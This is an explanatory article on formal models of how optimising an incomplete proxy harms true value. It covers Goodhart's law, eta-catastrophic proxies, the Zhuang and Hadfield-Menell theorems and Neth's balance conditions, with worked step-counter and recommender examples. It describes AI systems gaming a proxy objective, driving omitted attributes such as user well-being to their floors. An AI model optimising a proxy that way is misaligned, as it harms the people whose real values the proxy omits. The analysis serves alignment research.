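# When unlimited optimisation of a proxy for human values is catastrophic: the formal models

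## What does it mean to optimise a proxy, and when is the outcome catastrophic?

The fragility of value is the thesis that a future built on almost the right values could still be worth almost nothing. Its best-known statement is *Value is Fragile*, by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009). He imagines powerful minds that hold nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time. A mind that places no value on subjective experience goes on making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is not quite sure this case is possible. Another mind pursues the feelings people enjoy but not the events those feelings are about, so it feels that it has found the perfect lover without having found anyone.

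Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one human value whose omission alone would ruin everything, though he does not claim this of every value. He does not derive the claim, and says its full defence rests on about three quarters of his earlier posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. One commenter objected that the claim has no definite meaning unless someone specifies how to draw a "possible" value function at random. The objection is fair because Yudkowsky wrote that the bad outcome follows "with very high probability", which is undefined without a probability distribution.

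The computer scientist Stuart Russell later suggested a mechanism for this worry in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if people care about one of them. *Edge instantiation* gives the example of maximising the number of smiling faces, which leads to the tiniest possible faces because smaller ones leave room for more. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim is less obvious for a system that only has to bring its variables to ordinary, plausible values.

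In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described a related problem, observing that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces his remark to monetary measures that broke down after central banks adopted them as targets. Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law describes how a measure stops being informative, but it doesn't specify how much damage follows. The formal models exist largely to determine that.

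### The parts of the model

Suppose someone wants to be healthy and decides to walk as many steps as possible. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses step count as an everyday example of a proxy, along with test scores for education and citation counts for good research.

Health here is the **true value function**, which gives each state of the world a number for how good it is. Step count is the **proxy**, the function the person actually maximises. Health depends on several measurable aspects of life, or **attributes**, including exercise and sleep. The combinations of walking and sleeping that fit into a 24-hour day form the **feasible set**. Sleep has a **floor**, the lowest level physically possible, of zero hours. Step count does not depend on sleep, so sleep is an omitted attribute and step count is what Neth calls a **subset proxy**, one that depends on only some of the attributes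 that matter.

Nobody needs to be able to write down the true value function, and anyone who could would have little use for a proxy. Neth lets the function stand for moral, aesthetic or prudential value and allows it to include concerns such as fairness, so it doesn't commit anyone to a particular ethics.

### Optimisation as moving probability

"Optimising" could mean many procedures, from careful planning to blind trial and error. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, avoid choosing among them. They begin with a probability distribution over states of the world, which gives every state some chance, and treat optimisation as anything that shifts this distribution towards states the proxy ranks highly. A number k, the **optimising power**, says how far the shift has gone. An **optimiser** is then any rule that takes k, a proxy g and an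 initial distribution p, returns a new distribution, and meets these conditions:

- At k = 0 the distribution is still p.
- Raising k never lowers the expected value of the proxy.
- As k grows without limit, the probability that the proxy exceeds any level short of its highest value approaches 1.

Cross and colleagues add a fourth condition, that the expected value of the proxy approaches its highest value. For a proxy with finite upper and lower limits, this is already guaranteed when nearly all the probability sits near the top, because no state scores low enough for the small remainder to reduce the average much. Without such limits, one condition can hold without the other. An optimiser could raise the average while leaving almost all the probability on worthless states, by placing a shrinking share on ever more valuable ones. Philosophers disagree about whether a coherent set of values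 has to accept gambles of that kind. The theorems of Cross and colleagues concern bounded functions, so they do not depend on the answer.

All four conditions mention only the proxy. True value may do anything at all along the way. The conditions also say nothing about speed: one permitted optimiser jumps to a single top-ranked state as soon as k rises above zero. A more gradual one is the Boltzmann optimiser, which for a finite set of states gives state x the probability

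P(x) = p(x) · exp(k · g(x)) / Σ p(y) · exp(k · g(y))

Here p(x) is the probability of state x before optimisation, g(x) is its proxy score, and exp is the exponential function. The denominator sums over every state y so that the probabilities add up to 1. When k = 0, every exponential equals 1 and the distribution is unchanged. When k is positive, the odds of a higher-scoring state against a lower-scoring one grow by a factor of exp(k · d), where d is the difference between their scores.

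Invented numbers for the step counter show what this does to true value. Let there be four ways to spend a month.

| Way to spend the month | Initial probability | Proxy (steps) | True value (health) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on the sofa | 0.40 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Short daily walks | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Long daily walks | 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Walking through the night | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The Boltzmann formula then yields the following.

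| Optimising power k | Probability of walking through the night | Expected steps score | Expected health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 74% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.11 |

At first, optimising the proxy improves expected health, which rises from 0.57 to 0.77 as probability moves from the sofa mostly to the walks. But the sleepless month, initially nineteen times less likely than the long walks, has a slightly higher score. The difference is only 0.2, but at k = 20 it multiplies the odds of the sleepless month relative to the long walks by exp(4), about 55, making it almost three times as likely. The expected steps score keeps rising throughout, so someone who watched only the counter would not see that health had started to fall.

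### Catastrophe under every optimiser

For a chosen threshold η (eta), Cross and colleagues call a proxy **η-catastrophic** when its unlimited optimisation brings expected true value to η or below. More exactly, for every initial distribution and every optimiser, the limit superior of expected true value as k goes to infinity is at most η. The limit superior is the highest level to which the expectation keeps returning, so the definition also covers cases where the expectation never settles down. η must be lower than the highest true value of any state, since otherwise every function would qualify, including the true value function. A proxy is **catastrophic** without qualification when η is the lowest true value in the model.

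The gap between the best possible value and η measures the harm. Cross and colleagues call this gap the maximum regret, which seems to be a slip, because the loss is at least that large if true value ends at η or less.

The definition requires a bad outcome under every optimiser. Suppose the step counter has a maximum reading, so that long walks and walking through the night both score 1.0. The Boltzmann optimiser then scales both probabilities by the same factor, so the original odds of 19 to 1 between them stay the same however large k becomes. Expected health approaches 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. An optimiser that chooses only walking through the night ends at 0.1, and one that chooses only long walks ends at 0.9, the best health available. Because this last optimiser avoids the harm completely, the capped counter is not η-catastrophic for any η that the definition allows.

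Cross and colleagues prove that, in a finite world, every state that an η-catastrophic proxy ranks top has a true value of η or less. The converse also holds, because unlimited optimisation puts all the probability on top-ranked states. A proxy is therefore not η-catastrophic if even one of the states tied for first has a true value above η. The uncapped counter is catastrophic because its only top-ranked state is the least healthy of the four.

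Under this strict definition, a proxy is catastrophic only if the outcome would be bad even if humans could choose which optimiser the agent uses. This strengthens the result of Cross and colleagues that catastrophic proxies exist even among functions that agree with the true value function almost everywhere. However, a proxy that doesn't meet the definition is not necessarily safe. With the capped counter, the outcome depends entirely on how the optimiser breaks a tie, and nothing in the proxy favours a good choice. Whether trained AI systems behave like optimisers in this sense is a separate dispute.

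### Four yardsticks for a bad outcome

The definition of "catastrophic" just given compares the outcome with the worst state in the model. Other authors make different comparisons, often in much the same words. In the step-counter example, optimising the uncapped counter always leads to walking through the night, and changing only the health value of that state shows how four of these comparisons differ.

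**Short of the best possible.** If the sleepless month were worth 0.8, maximising steps without limit would yield a true value of 0.8, while the long walks would yield 0.9. Neth calls this difference the ideal proxy loss, defined as the best feasible true value minus the true value at the proxy's maximum. Such a loss is a mild fault and may be worth accepting. Neth notes that maximising the proxy is better if discovering and maximising the true value function would sacrifice more value than the ideal proxy loss.

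**Below the status quo.** The status quo is the state of the world before the agent starts to optimise, worth about 0.57 here in expectation. A sleepless month worth 0.8 is better than that, but if it is worth only 0.4, the person would have done better never to buy the counter. This is the relevant comparison for anyone deciding whether to switch a system on. Neth calls the shortfall from the status quo the actual proxy loss. It can never exceed the ideal loss, because the status quo is itself feasible and so can't be better than the best feasible outcome.

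A proxy is catastrophic only if optimising it leads to the lowest value possible in the model. If the sleepless month is worth 0.4, the counter is not catastrophic, because the month on the sofa is less healthy, at 0.3. The counter becomes catastrophic only if the sleepless month is worth 0.3 or less, as with the original 0.1. This definition doesn't measure the size of the loss, which has to be read from the values themselves. If the four months were worth between 0.80 and 0.90, a proxy that led to 0.80 would count as catastrophic even though the loss would be small.

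**Below every bound.** By this standard, an outcome is catastrophic when true value can fall below any given level. This requires a true value function with no lower limit, which rules out a health score that stops at zero. The standard covers two different claims. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, write of "arbitrarily low overall utility". They mean that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete proxy brings true value down to any chosen level or lower, provided the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. Once the floors are fixed, the loss is finite. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct a case where the loss is unbounded within a single world. They model optimisation as keeping only the options with the highest proxy scores, and expected true value tends to minus infinity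 as the selection grows stricter.

In this literature, the labels "weak" and "strong" do not correspond to fixed standards of comparison. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. These definitions compare more optimisation with less, and refer to neither the status quo nor the worst possible outcome. A year later, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) used the same terms with different definitions. In its table, the law is strong if the goal falls to its minimum and weak if the goal stays below its maximum. If true value peaks at 0.8 under optimisation and then sinks to 0.7 on a scale that runs down to zero, the law is strong by the earlier paper's definition and weak by the later one's.

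Yudkowsky's statements shift in the same way. *Value is Fragile* says that losing one critical value makes the future "null", which places it at the bottom of the scale. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* says that losing sympathy, boredom or consciousness would cost "most of the expected value of the Future". This second claim compares the outcome with the best future, and a future could lose most of its potential value and still be better than the present.

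The yardsticks also require different amounts of information about the true value function. Saying that an outcome falls short of the best requires knowing only which states are best. Comparing single states with the status quo or the bottom requires a ranking. Saying that value falls "below every bound" requires actual numbers, because rescaling an unlimited range of values to fit between 0 and 1 preserves every ranking but removes the infinite loss. Neth makes much the same point about the conditions he studies, and counts it in favour of the comparisons that need less information.

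Whether unlimited optimisation of a proxy is catastrophic therefore depends on what the outcome is compared with. If walking through the night is worth 0.4, maximising steps leaves the walker worse off than before and much worse off than in the best month available, but still better off than on the sofa.

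## What happens to an attribute that the proxy leaves out?

In the Greek story, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, then starves because his food turns to gold too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell begin with Midas because his wish mentioned only gold, though he also cared about eating. Their model explains more generally why an omitted attribute declines: resources are limited, so an agent can get more of what its proxy measures by taking resources away from everything else.

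They treat this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party, the principal, depends on another, the agent, whose goals may differ. Economists have long known that contracts between such parties leave things out, because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and working out every possible case takes too much effort. Someone who writes an objective for an AI system has the same difficulties.

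### A world with a budget

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about.

- The true value function U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of anything is better if nothing else changes.
- The cost function C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A state s is affordable if C(s) ≤ 0.
- The feasible set contains the affordable states in which no attribute is below its floor.
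- The proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The theorems assume that it is continuous and strictly increasing in those J.

Because the cost function is strictly increasing, an agent that has used up the budget can raise one attribute only by lowering another. For the same reason, lowering an attribute always frees some resources, however low it already is.

The agent starts at the status quo and changes the state gradually, staying inside the feasible set. Beyond that, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that the proxy score approaches the highest level it can reach, or grows without limit if there is no highest level. The human knows nothing else about how the agent will behave.

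### Why omitted attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 states that if the agent's path converges to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state.

The step counter shows why. Suppose the agent has settled on a final state in which sleep, which the counter ignores, is still above its floor. Lowering sleep slightly would reduce the cost without changing the proxy score. The agent could then use the freed resources for more walking, and because the cost function is continuous, some small increase would fit the budget. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so an agent that pushes its proxy as high as possible would not have stopped at the original state.

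Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, described the result in his Alignment Newsletter as the AI system taking whatever resources an unspecified attribute was using and applying them elsewhere. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its publication count. The count doesn't measure significance or originality, so the department floods journals with variations of the same paper.

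The proof doesn't use true value, so Neth points out that the theorem also covers a proxy that people don't value for itself and chose only because it correlates with something they do value. If they care only about x and the agent maximises y, x still ends at its minimum, whatever the correlation between x and y was beforehand.

Theorem 1 does not establish how bad the final state is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this state may even be optimal, which could happen if the omitted attribute contributes so little that the best feasible world has as little of it as possible. The theorem also does not establish how fast the omitted attributes fall, which Neth notes would require further assumptions about the agent's path.

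### A recommender system that loses 29 per cent

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a constraint that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space.

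Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer therefore builds a proxy from revenue and quality alone. The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the outcome but do not state the totals, which follow from the two formulas. The best feasible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the plain sum of revenue and quality, it is highest when each of these is about 7.07 (the square root of 50) and the other two attributes are zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is 29 per cent below the best feasible total.

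The next table shows one possible path from an invented starting state, with revenue and quality at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 6 | 6.00 | 18.00 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5.00 | 5 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 6.40 | 3 | 12.81 | 18.81 |
| 7.00 | 1 | 14.00 | 16.00 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

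At first the system only uses up spare capacity, and true value rises. It then continues past the state with the highest true value because the proxy score can still rise. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by 0.14 and lowering true value by 1.86.

Other incomplete proxies also cause limited losses here. A proxy that counts one attribute ends with a total of 10, half the best value. A proxy that adds up three attributes ends at about 17.3. Even a proxy for two attributes that strongly favours one over the other can't end below 10.

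These losses are far less severe than the "arbitrarily low overall utility" in the paper's abstract because the attributes are squared in the budget. Lowering well-being from 1 to 0 frees one unit of the budget, but lowering it from 0 to −1 uses that unit up again, because the square of −1 is also 1. The agent therefore has no reason to push well-being below zero, even if its floor is much lower.

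In the paper's plots, true value eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy counts, because the system started in a good state, one worth more than 14.1. The caption mistakenly says this happens because the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2. The model requires a strictly increasing cost function, and a sum of squares is not strictly increasing below zero. If the floors are zero, the cost function meets this requirement, but the floors are then too high for an unlimited loss.

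### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 concerns how far true value can fall. For a chosen level u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem **u-costly** if it meets two conditions. If the proxy score converges to its highest attainable level, true value must end at u or below. If the score only keeps returning close to that level, true value must keep returning to u or below. The threshold u plays the same role as η in the definition of an η-catastrophic proxy.

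Two conditions together guarantee this result for any incomplete proxy:

- **Compactness.** For every level u, the affordable states with a true value of at least u form a compact set.
- **A low floor.** At least one omitted attribute has a floor below some level B, which depends on u, the proxy and the other floors.

The full theorem states that compactness holds if and only if such a B exists for every u, for every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits something, and for every attribute the proxy omits. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to the version first submitted, describes compactness alone as the key criterion, although its statement of the theorem already includes the floor. The published paper rightly names both compactness and the floor, since the recommender with its floors at zero shows how much a high floor can protect.

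A set is compact if it is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and bounded, meaning that it fits inside some finite box. The cost and true value functions are continuous, so the sets in Theorem 2 are always closed and only need to be bounded. Compactness therefore means that no attribute can increase or decrease without limit while the state satisfies the cost constraint and has a true value of at least u. The condition leaves out the floors, because they would prevent any attribute from decreasing without limit. It also rules out any true value function that has a lowest level, which Neth considers implausible.

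The recommender satisfies both conditions if we replace each square in the constraint with a power of two, so that 2^r + 2^q + 2^d + 2^w may not exceed 128, where the letters stand for revenue, quality, diversity and well-being. The best total is still 20, with every attribute at 5. But lowering an attribute now always leaves more room for the others, because a power of two keeps shrinking as its exponent falls and never reaches zero.

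The altered example is compact. No attribute can exceed 7, because 2^7 alone is 128. If one attribute were below −21, the total would be negative, because the other three can add at most 21. So in every feasible state with a total of at least zero, each attribute lies between −21 and 7. The same reasoning gives bounds for any other minimum total.

Suppose the proxy is again revenue plus quality, and diversity has a floor of zero. The result then depends on the floor for well-being.

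| Floor for well-being | Final revenue and quality, each | Final diversity | Final true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.98 | 0 | 11.95 |
| −10 | 5.99 | 0 | 1.98 |
| −20 | 5.99 | 0 | −8.02 |
| −100 | 5.99 | 0 | −88.02 |

Lowering the floor reduces true value by nearly as much and barely raises the proxy score. Moving it from −20 to −100 reduces well-being by 80 units and adds about 0.00000002 to the proxy score. Only an agent that pursues its proxy without limit would lower the floor for so small a gain.

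Cross and colleagues summarise the theorem as giving conditions under which all proxies that miss one attribute are catastrophic. This goes too far, because a catastrophe by their own definition would require all four attributes to end at their floors, and in the last row of the table revenue and quality are close to 6. The theorem shows that true value ends below u, which can happen without reaching the worst state.

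### How the proof works

The first half of the proof shows that compactness and a low floor make the problem u-costly. Compactness guarantees that the proxy score reaches a maximum among the feasible states worth at least u. (If there are no such states, true value is already below u.) Suppose an omitted attribute is above its floor in the state that reaches this maximum. As in Theorem 1, the agent can then lower that attribute a little and raise one that the proxy counts, which gives a feasible state with a score above the maximum. Once the agent's score passes the maximum, true value must be below u, and it stays there as long as the score remains above the maximum.

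If u is zero in the altered recommender, the state with the highest proxy score among those with a true value of at least zero has revenue and quality at about 5.99, diversity at 0 and well-being at about −11.98. The level B is therefore about −12. This fits the table, where true value is positive with a floor of −10 and negative with a floor of −20.

The second half shows that without compactness, some incomplete proxy avoids catastrophe. Neth gives a simple example with two attributes, x and y, where the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and true value is x + 2y. A unit of either attribute uses the same resources, but a unit of y is worth twice as much. An agent that maximises y and ignores x therefore moves resources from the less valuable attribute to the more valuable one. Lowering the floor for x from 0 to −10 raises the true value of the result from 10 to 20.

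The same world also has a harmful proxy. An agent that maximises x and ignores y ends with a true value of 5 if the floor for y is 0, and −5 if the floor is −10. So when the compactness condition fails, there is no guarantee that every incomplete proxy does unlimited damage, but some can still be harmful.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a harmless proxy for the general case. If the set is not compact, it contains an endless sequence of states, all worth at least u, along which some attribute grows or falls forever. If the attribute grows, the proxy includes only that attribute. If it falls, the proxy includes all the others, with a formula chosen so that the score rises along the sequence. The agent can visit these states in turn, passing between each consecutive pair through a state that has the lower of their two levels for each attribute and is therefore feasible. The proxy score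 rises without limit, but true value repeatedly returns to u or above. When the attribute falls forever, this path is possible only if the attribute's lower bound is ignored, so the second half of the proof fits the model less well than the first.

### Diminishing returns and rising costs

Compactness is hard to check directly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore offer a simpler test based on the **sensitivity** of an attribute, which measures how much true value a small increase in the attribute buys per unit of resources:

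sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The numerator is the rate at which true value rises with the attribute, and the denominator is the rate at which cost rises. Sensitivity falls as the attribute grows if people care less about each additional unit, if each additional unit costs more, or both.

In the original recommender, with squared costs, an attribute at level x has sensitivity 1/(2x). At the invented starting state, the sensitivity is 1/6 for revenue and quality and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so moving resources towards the proxy's attributes increases true value. At the best state, all four sensitivities are 1/10 and no move helps. Once revenue has reached 7 and well-being has fallen to 1, their sensitivities are 1/14 and 1/2, so each unit of resources moved from well-being to revenue destroys seven times as much value as it creates.

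Proposition 1 states that compactness holds if three things are true:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute increases, and it tends to zero.
- True value and cost are both *additively separable*, meaning that each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute apiece.
- An additional unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed positive amount.

For example, suppose one unit of resources produces one unit of either of two attributes, and each additional unit of an attribute is worth half as much as the one before. The agent starts at a level where the next unit of either would add 1 to true value. If it moves ten units of resources from the omitted attribute to the counted one, true value gains 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, just under 2 in total, from the counted attribute and loses 2 + 4 + 8 and so on up to 1,024, a total of 2,046, from the omitted one.

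The third condition makes this reasoning work for very low levels of the attribute. It ensures that lowering the attribute keeps releasing resources at a steady rate. Those resources are worth at least as much at those levels as before, so true value keeps falling too.

To prove the proposition, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell follow straight rays outwards from the starting state and show that every ray eventually exceeds the budget or drops below u. This is not quite enough, because a curved region can stretch to infinity even though every ray leaves it. A change of units completes the proof. If we measure each attribute by how much of the budget it uses, the budget becomes a plain sum and falling sensitivity becomes ordinary diminishing returns. The states within the budget that are worth at least u then form a convex set, which contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points.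 A closed convex set that contains no ray must be bounded.

The three conditions are sufficient for compactness but not necessary. The version with powers of two is compact even though it breaks the third condition, because the resources needed for an additional unit of the attribute shrink towards zero as the attribute falls. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of the paper, the three conditions and a low floor together make the outcome worse than not using the AI system at all. This follows from Theorem 2 if one sets u just below the value of the status quo.

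### What the first reviewers doubted

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper in 2020, published the four reviews. One reviewer thought that the results depended heavily on the assumptions of strict increase, and that a hurried reader could think the theorems showed more than they did. In this reviewer's paraphrase, Theorem 2 is almost a tautology: moving very far must ruin true value unless there is a way to move very far without ruining it.

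The paraphrase describes the mechanism fairly, since the first half of the proof needs only one small trade. But it omits that the theorem covers every incomplete proxy and every route the agent could take. The mistake in the recommender example suggests that the conditions are less obvious than they look.

The same reviewer suggested a linear true value function and a convex cost function, and raised the score to 7 when the authors agreed to use them. The recommender in the published paper uses both, although the theorems remain general.

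Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper assumes that true value increases with every attribute. Another reviewer saw no justification for this. The objection is reasonable, because many things are good only up to a point; sixteen hours of sleep are not better than eight. But the assumption matters less than it seems to, because neither Theorem 1 nor the first half of Theorem 2 uses it. Both depend on the proxy and the cost function being strictly increasing.

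The assumption about cost is the most questionable, because it implies that making an omitted attribute worse always frees something for the agent to use. Neglect often does, as when a company stops moderating a forum and saves the moderators' wages. But once the last moderator has gone, there are no more wages to save, and deliberately making the forum unpleasant would take extra effort. In such a world, an omitted attribute stops falling when lowering it further saves nothing, just as well-being stops falling at zero in the original recommender.

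The reviewer who had asked for simpler functions also called additive separability an incredibly strong assumption. It excludes cases in which one attribute affects the value of another, as when good health makes free time more valuable. Only Proposition 1 needs the assumption, so the objection does not affect either theorem.

The most basic disagreement came from a reviewer who rejected the setup of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model altogether, arguing that it presupposes an AI system able to perform arbitrary tasks, which no system could do in 2020. The reviewer also doubted that a single unchanging number could capture human preferences over broad and general tasks. The theorems do not require such a system; a recommender, for example, has a narrow task and can still trade diversity for clicks. The second objection is more serious, because "true value falls below u" has no clear meaning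 if people's values have no fixed overall ranking. The meta-reviewer noted this philosophical concern and doubts about real-world applicability, but considered the planned revisions a reasonable answer only to the complaint that the conditions and results were hard to follow.

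## When does leaving something out make things worse than doing nothing?

Theorem 1 shows that an agent maximising an incomplete proxy drives every omitted attribute to its floor, but the result could still be an improvement on the present. Neth (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) states the case against such proxies as a short argument: maximising the proxy leaves every omitted attribute at its floor, which is bad, so maximising the proxy is bad.

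Theorem 1 proves the first premise, so the argument depends on the claim that a world is bad when its omitted attributes are at their minimum values. For this claim, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on compactness, the condition that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the state remains feasible and its true value stays above a given level. Neth thinks this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another, and he proposes two conditions to replace it.

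### One proxy, two starting points

Neth's example has two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and true value is x + y. A state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither attribute is below zero. True value is highest when both attributes equal log₂ 10, about 3.32, which gives a total of about 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the agent maximises happiness alone. It lets beauty fall to zero, where 2^y is 1, so 2^x can rise to 19. Happiness and true value are then both log₂ 19, about 4.25.

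If the world started at (3, 3), worth 6, people have lost 1.75. If it started at (2, 2), worth 4, they have gained 0.25 and were right to switch the agent on. Compactness holds in both cases because it doesn't involve the starting point or the floors, so it can't by itself show that a proxy does harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that their theorem also requires a low floor. In this example, beauty's floor of zero is too high for the theorem to predict a loss from (2, 2).

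Neth keeps both floors at zero. The other rows of this table follow from his formulas but do not appear in his paper.

| Floor for beauty | Final happiness | Final true value | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 | +2.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 | −2.71 | −0.71 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −11.68 | −9.68 |

From (3, 3), the agent does harm whenever the floor for beauty is below 2. From (2, 2), the gain disappears once the floor is below about −0.26. Neth's objection is correct, but in his own example the floor only narrowly protects people. Even from (2, 2), the agent misses most of the possible gain. An agent that first spent the unused budget on happiness would gain 2 units by reaching (4, 2), worth 6, and then lose 1.75 of them.

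### When there is a limit to how bad things can get

Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every true value function with a lower bound. Suppose no state can be worth less than zero. Then the set of feasible states worth at least zero contains every feasible state, including those with arbitrarily low attributes, so it is not compact. Yet proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth adds that unbounded value functions are suspect anyway, because they cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

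To show that the failure doesn't need unbounded value, he replaces x + y with the sigmoid function

σ(x + y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

which rises from near 0 to near 1 as the sum increases. It ranks the states in the same order as before, so the best state and the state where the proxy ends are the same too. Neth does not calculate the loss, but the formula gives it. The best state is worth 0.9987. With both floors at zero the proxy leads to 0.986, a loss of about 1 per cent. If the floor for beauty is −10, it leads to 0.0034, which is a loss of more than 99 per cent. A bounded function rules out an infinite loss, but it leaves room for a nearly total one.

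This objection is easier to answer than the one about floors. In the sigmoid example, compactness fails only at the bottom of the scale. The feasible states worth at least 0.01 form a compact set, because their attributes must add up to at least −4.6. The half of Theorem 2 that predicts harm needs compactness only at the level in question, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could have limited the condition to levels above the lower bound. With a low enough floor, optimising the proxy would then push true value below any such level. This repair would not cover every bounded function. If happiness and beauty each contributed a separate, bounded amount, a lack of beauty could never cancel the contribution from happiness.

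### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth's replacements are conditions on the feasible set, which already includes the floors.

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its floor in the status quo, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than the status quo.

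Both conclusions follow from Theorem 1. Optimising the proxy leads to a state where every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Under Minimal Balance, no such state is optimal, so the agent cannot reach the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, every such state is worse than the status quo, so people would have been better off leaving the agent switched off.

Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance. Under Actual Balance, the status quo is better than any state with all the omitted attributes at their floors. The best feasible state is at least as good as the status quo, so it can't be one of those states. Minimal Balance doesn't imply Actual Balance. In the happiness example, the best state has beauty at 3.32, so Minimal Balance holds whether the start is (3, 3) or (2, 2). Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), because no state without beauty has a value above 4.25, but it fails from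 (2, 2).

Compactness doesn't even guarantee Minimal Balance. Neth changes the budget to 2^(x + 3) + 2^y ≤ 20, so that x uses eight times as much of it, and sets true value at x + 2y. With floors at zero, the best state has x at zero, and an agent that maximises y reaches that state. If the floor for x is lowered to −10, the best state has x at about −0.26, but the agent takes x down to −10 and ends with a true value of about −1.4. Neth's conditions therefore depend on the floors as much as Theorem 2 does, but they have the advantage that nobody can claim they hold without considering the floors.

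If Actual Balance holds for one attribute, it counts against every proxy that omits that attribute, whatever else the proxy includes. When true value is continuous, any such proxy is η-catastrophic in the sense of Cross and colleagues, where η is the highest true value attainable with the attribute at its floor. For a proxy that ignores beauty, η is 4.25. Cross and colleagues' definition does not compare η with the status quo, but under Actual Balance η is below the status quo's true value.

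### How much measurement each condition needs

Neth compares the conditions by how far one can rescale true value without affecting them. Compactness survives a change of unit and zero point, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not the sigmoid, even though the sigmoid keeps every state in the same order. Actual Balance survives any rescaling that preserves the order of the states, because it depends only on which of two states is better. Minimal Balance survives any change that leaves the same states at the top, even if it reorders all the rest.

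A person can therefore accept either of Neth's conditions without believing that goodness comes in precise amounts. The ordering behind Actual Balance can leave some pairs of states unranked, but it must rank the status quo above every feasible state in which the chosen attribute is at its minimum. Some of these comparisons are hard. A person who can't say whether today's world is better than one with no beauty and a great deal of happiness can't assert Actual Balance for beauty.

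The conditions also don't determine the size of the harm. To measure it, Neth returns to numerical values and the two proxy losses. The ideal loss is measured from the best feasible state, and the actual loss from the status quo. Minimal Balance makes the ideal loss positive, and Actual Balance makes the actual loss positive. In the happiness example with floors at zero, the ideal loss is 2.40 from either start. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). The difference between the two losses is always the amount by which the status quo could be improved, here 0.64 and 2.64 respectively, and doesn't depend on the proxy.

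The ideal loss is also the most value worth giving up to find and maximise the true value function instead. It is 2.40 units with floors at zero, and 12.32 with the floor for beauty at −10. If several states tie for the highest proxy score, Neth suggests using the one with the lowest true value as a worst case.

### Does Actual Balance assume what it should explain?

In a world with one counted and one omitted attribute, Actual Balance holds exactly when optimising the proxy leaves things worse than the status quo. In Neth's example, the proxy counts happiness and omits beauty, so Actual Balance requires every state with beauty at its minimum to be worse than the status quo. The best of these states is the one with the most happiness, which is where the proxy leads. If that state is worse than the status quo, so are all the others. The condition therefore can't explain why the proxy does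 harm in this example.

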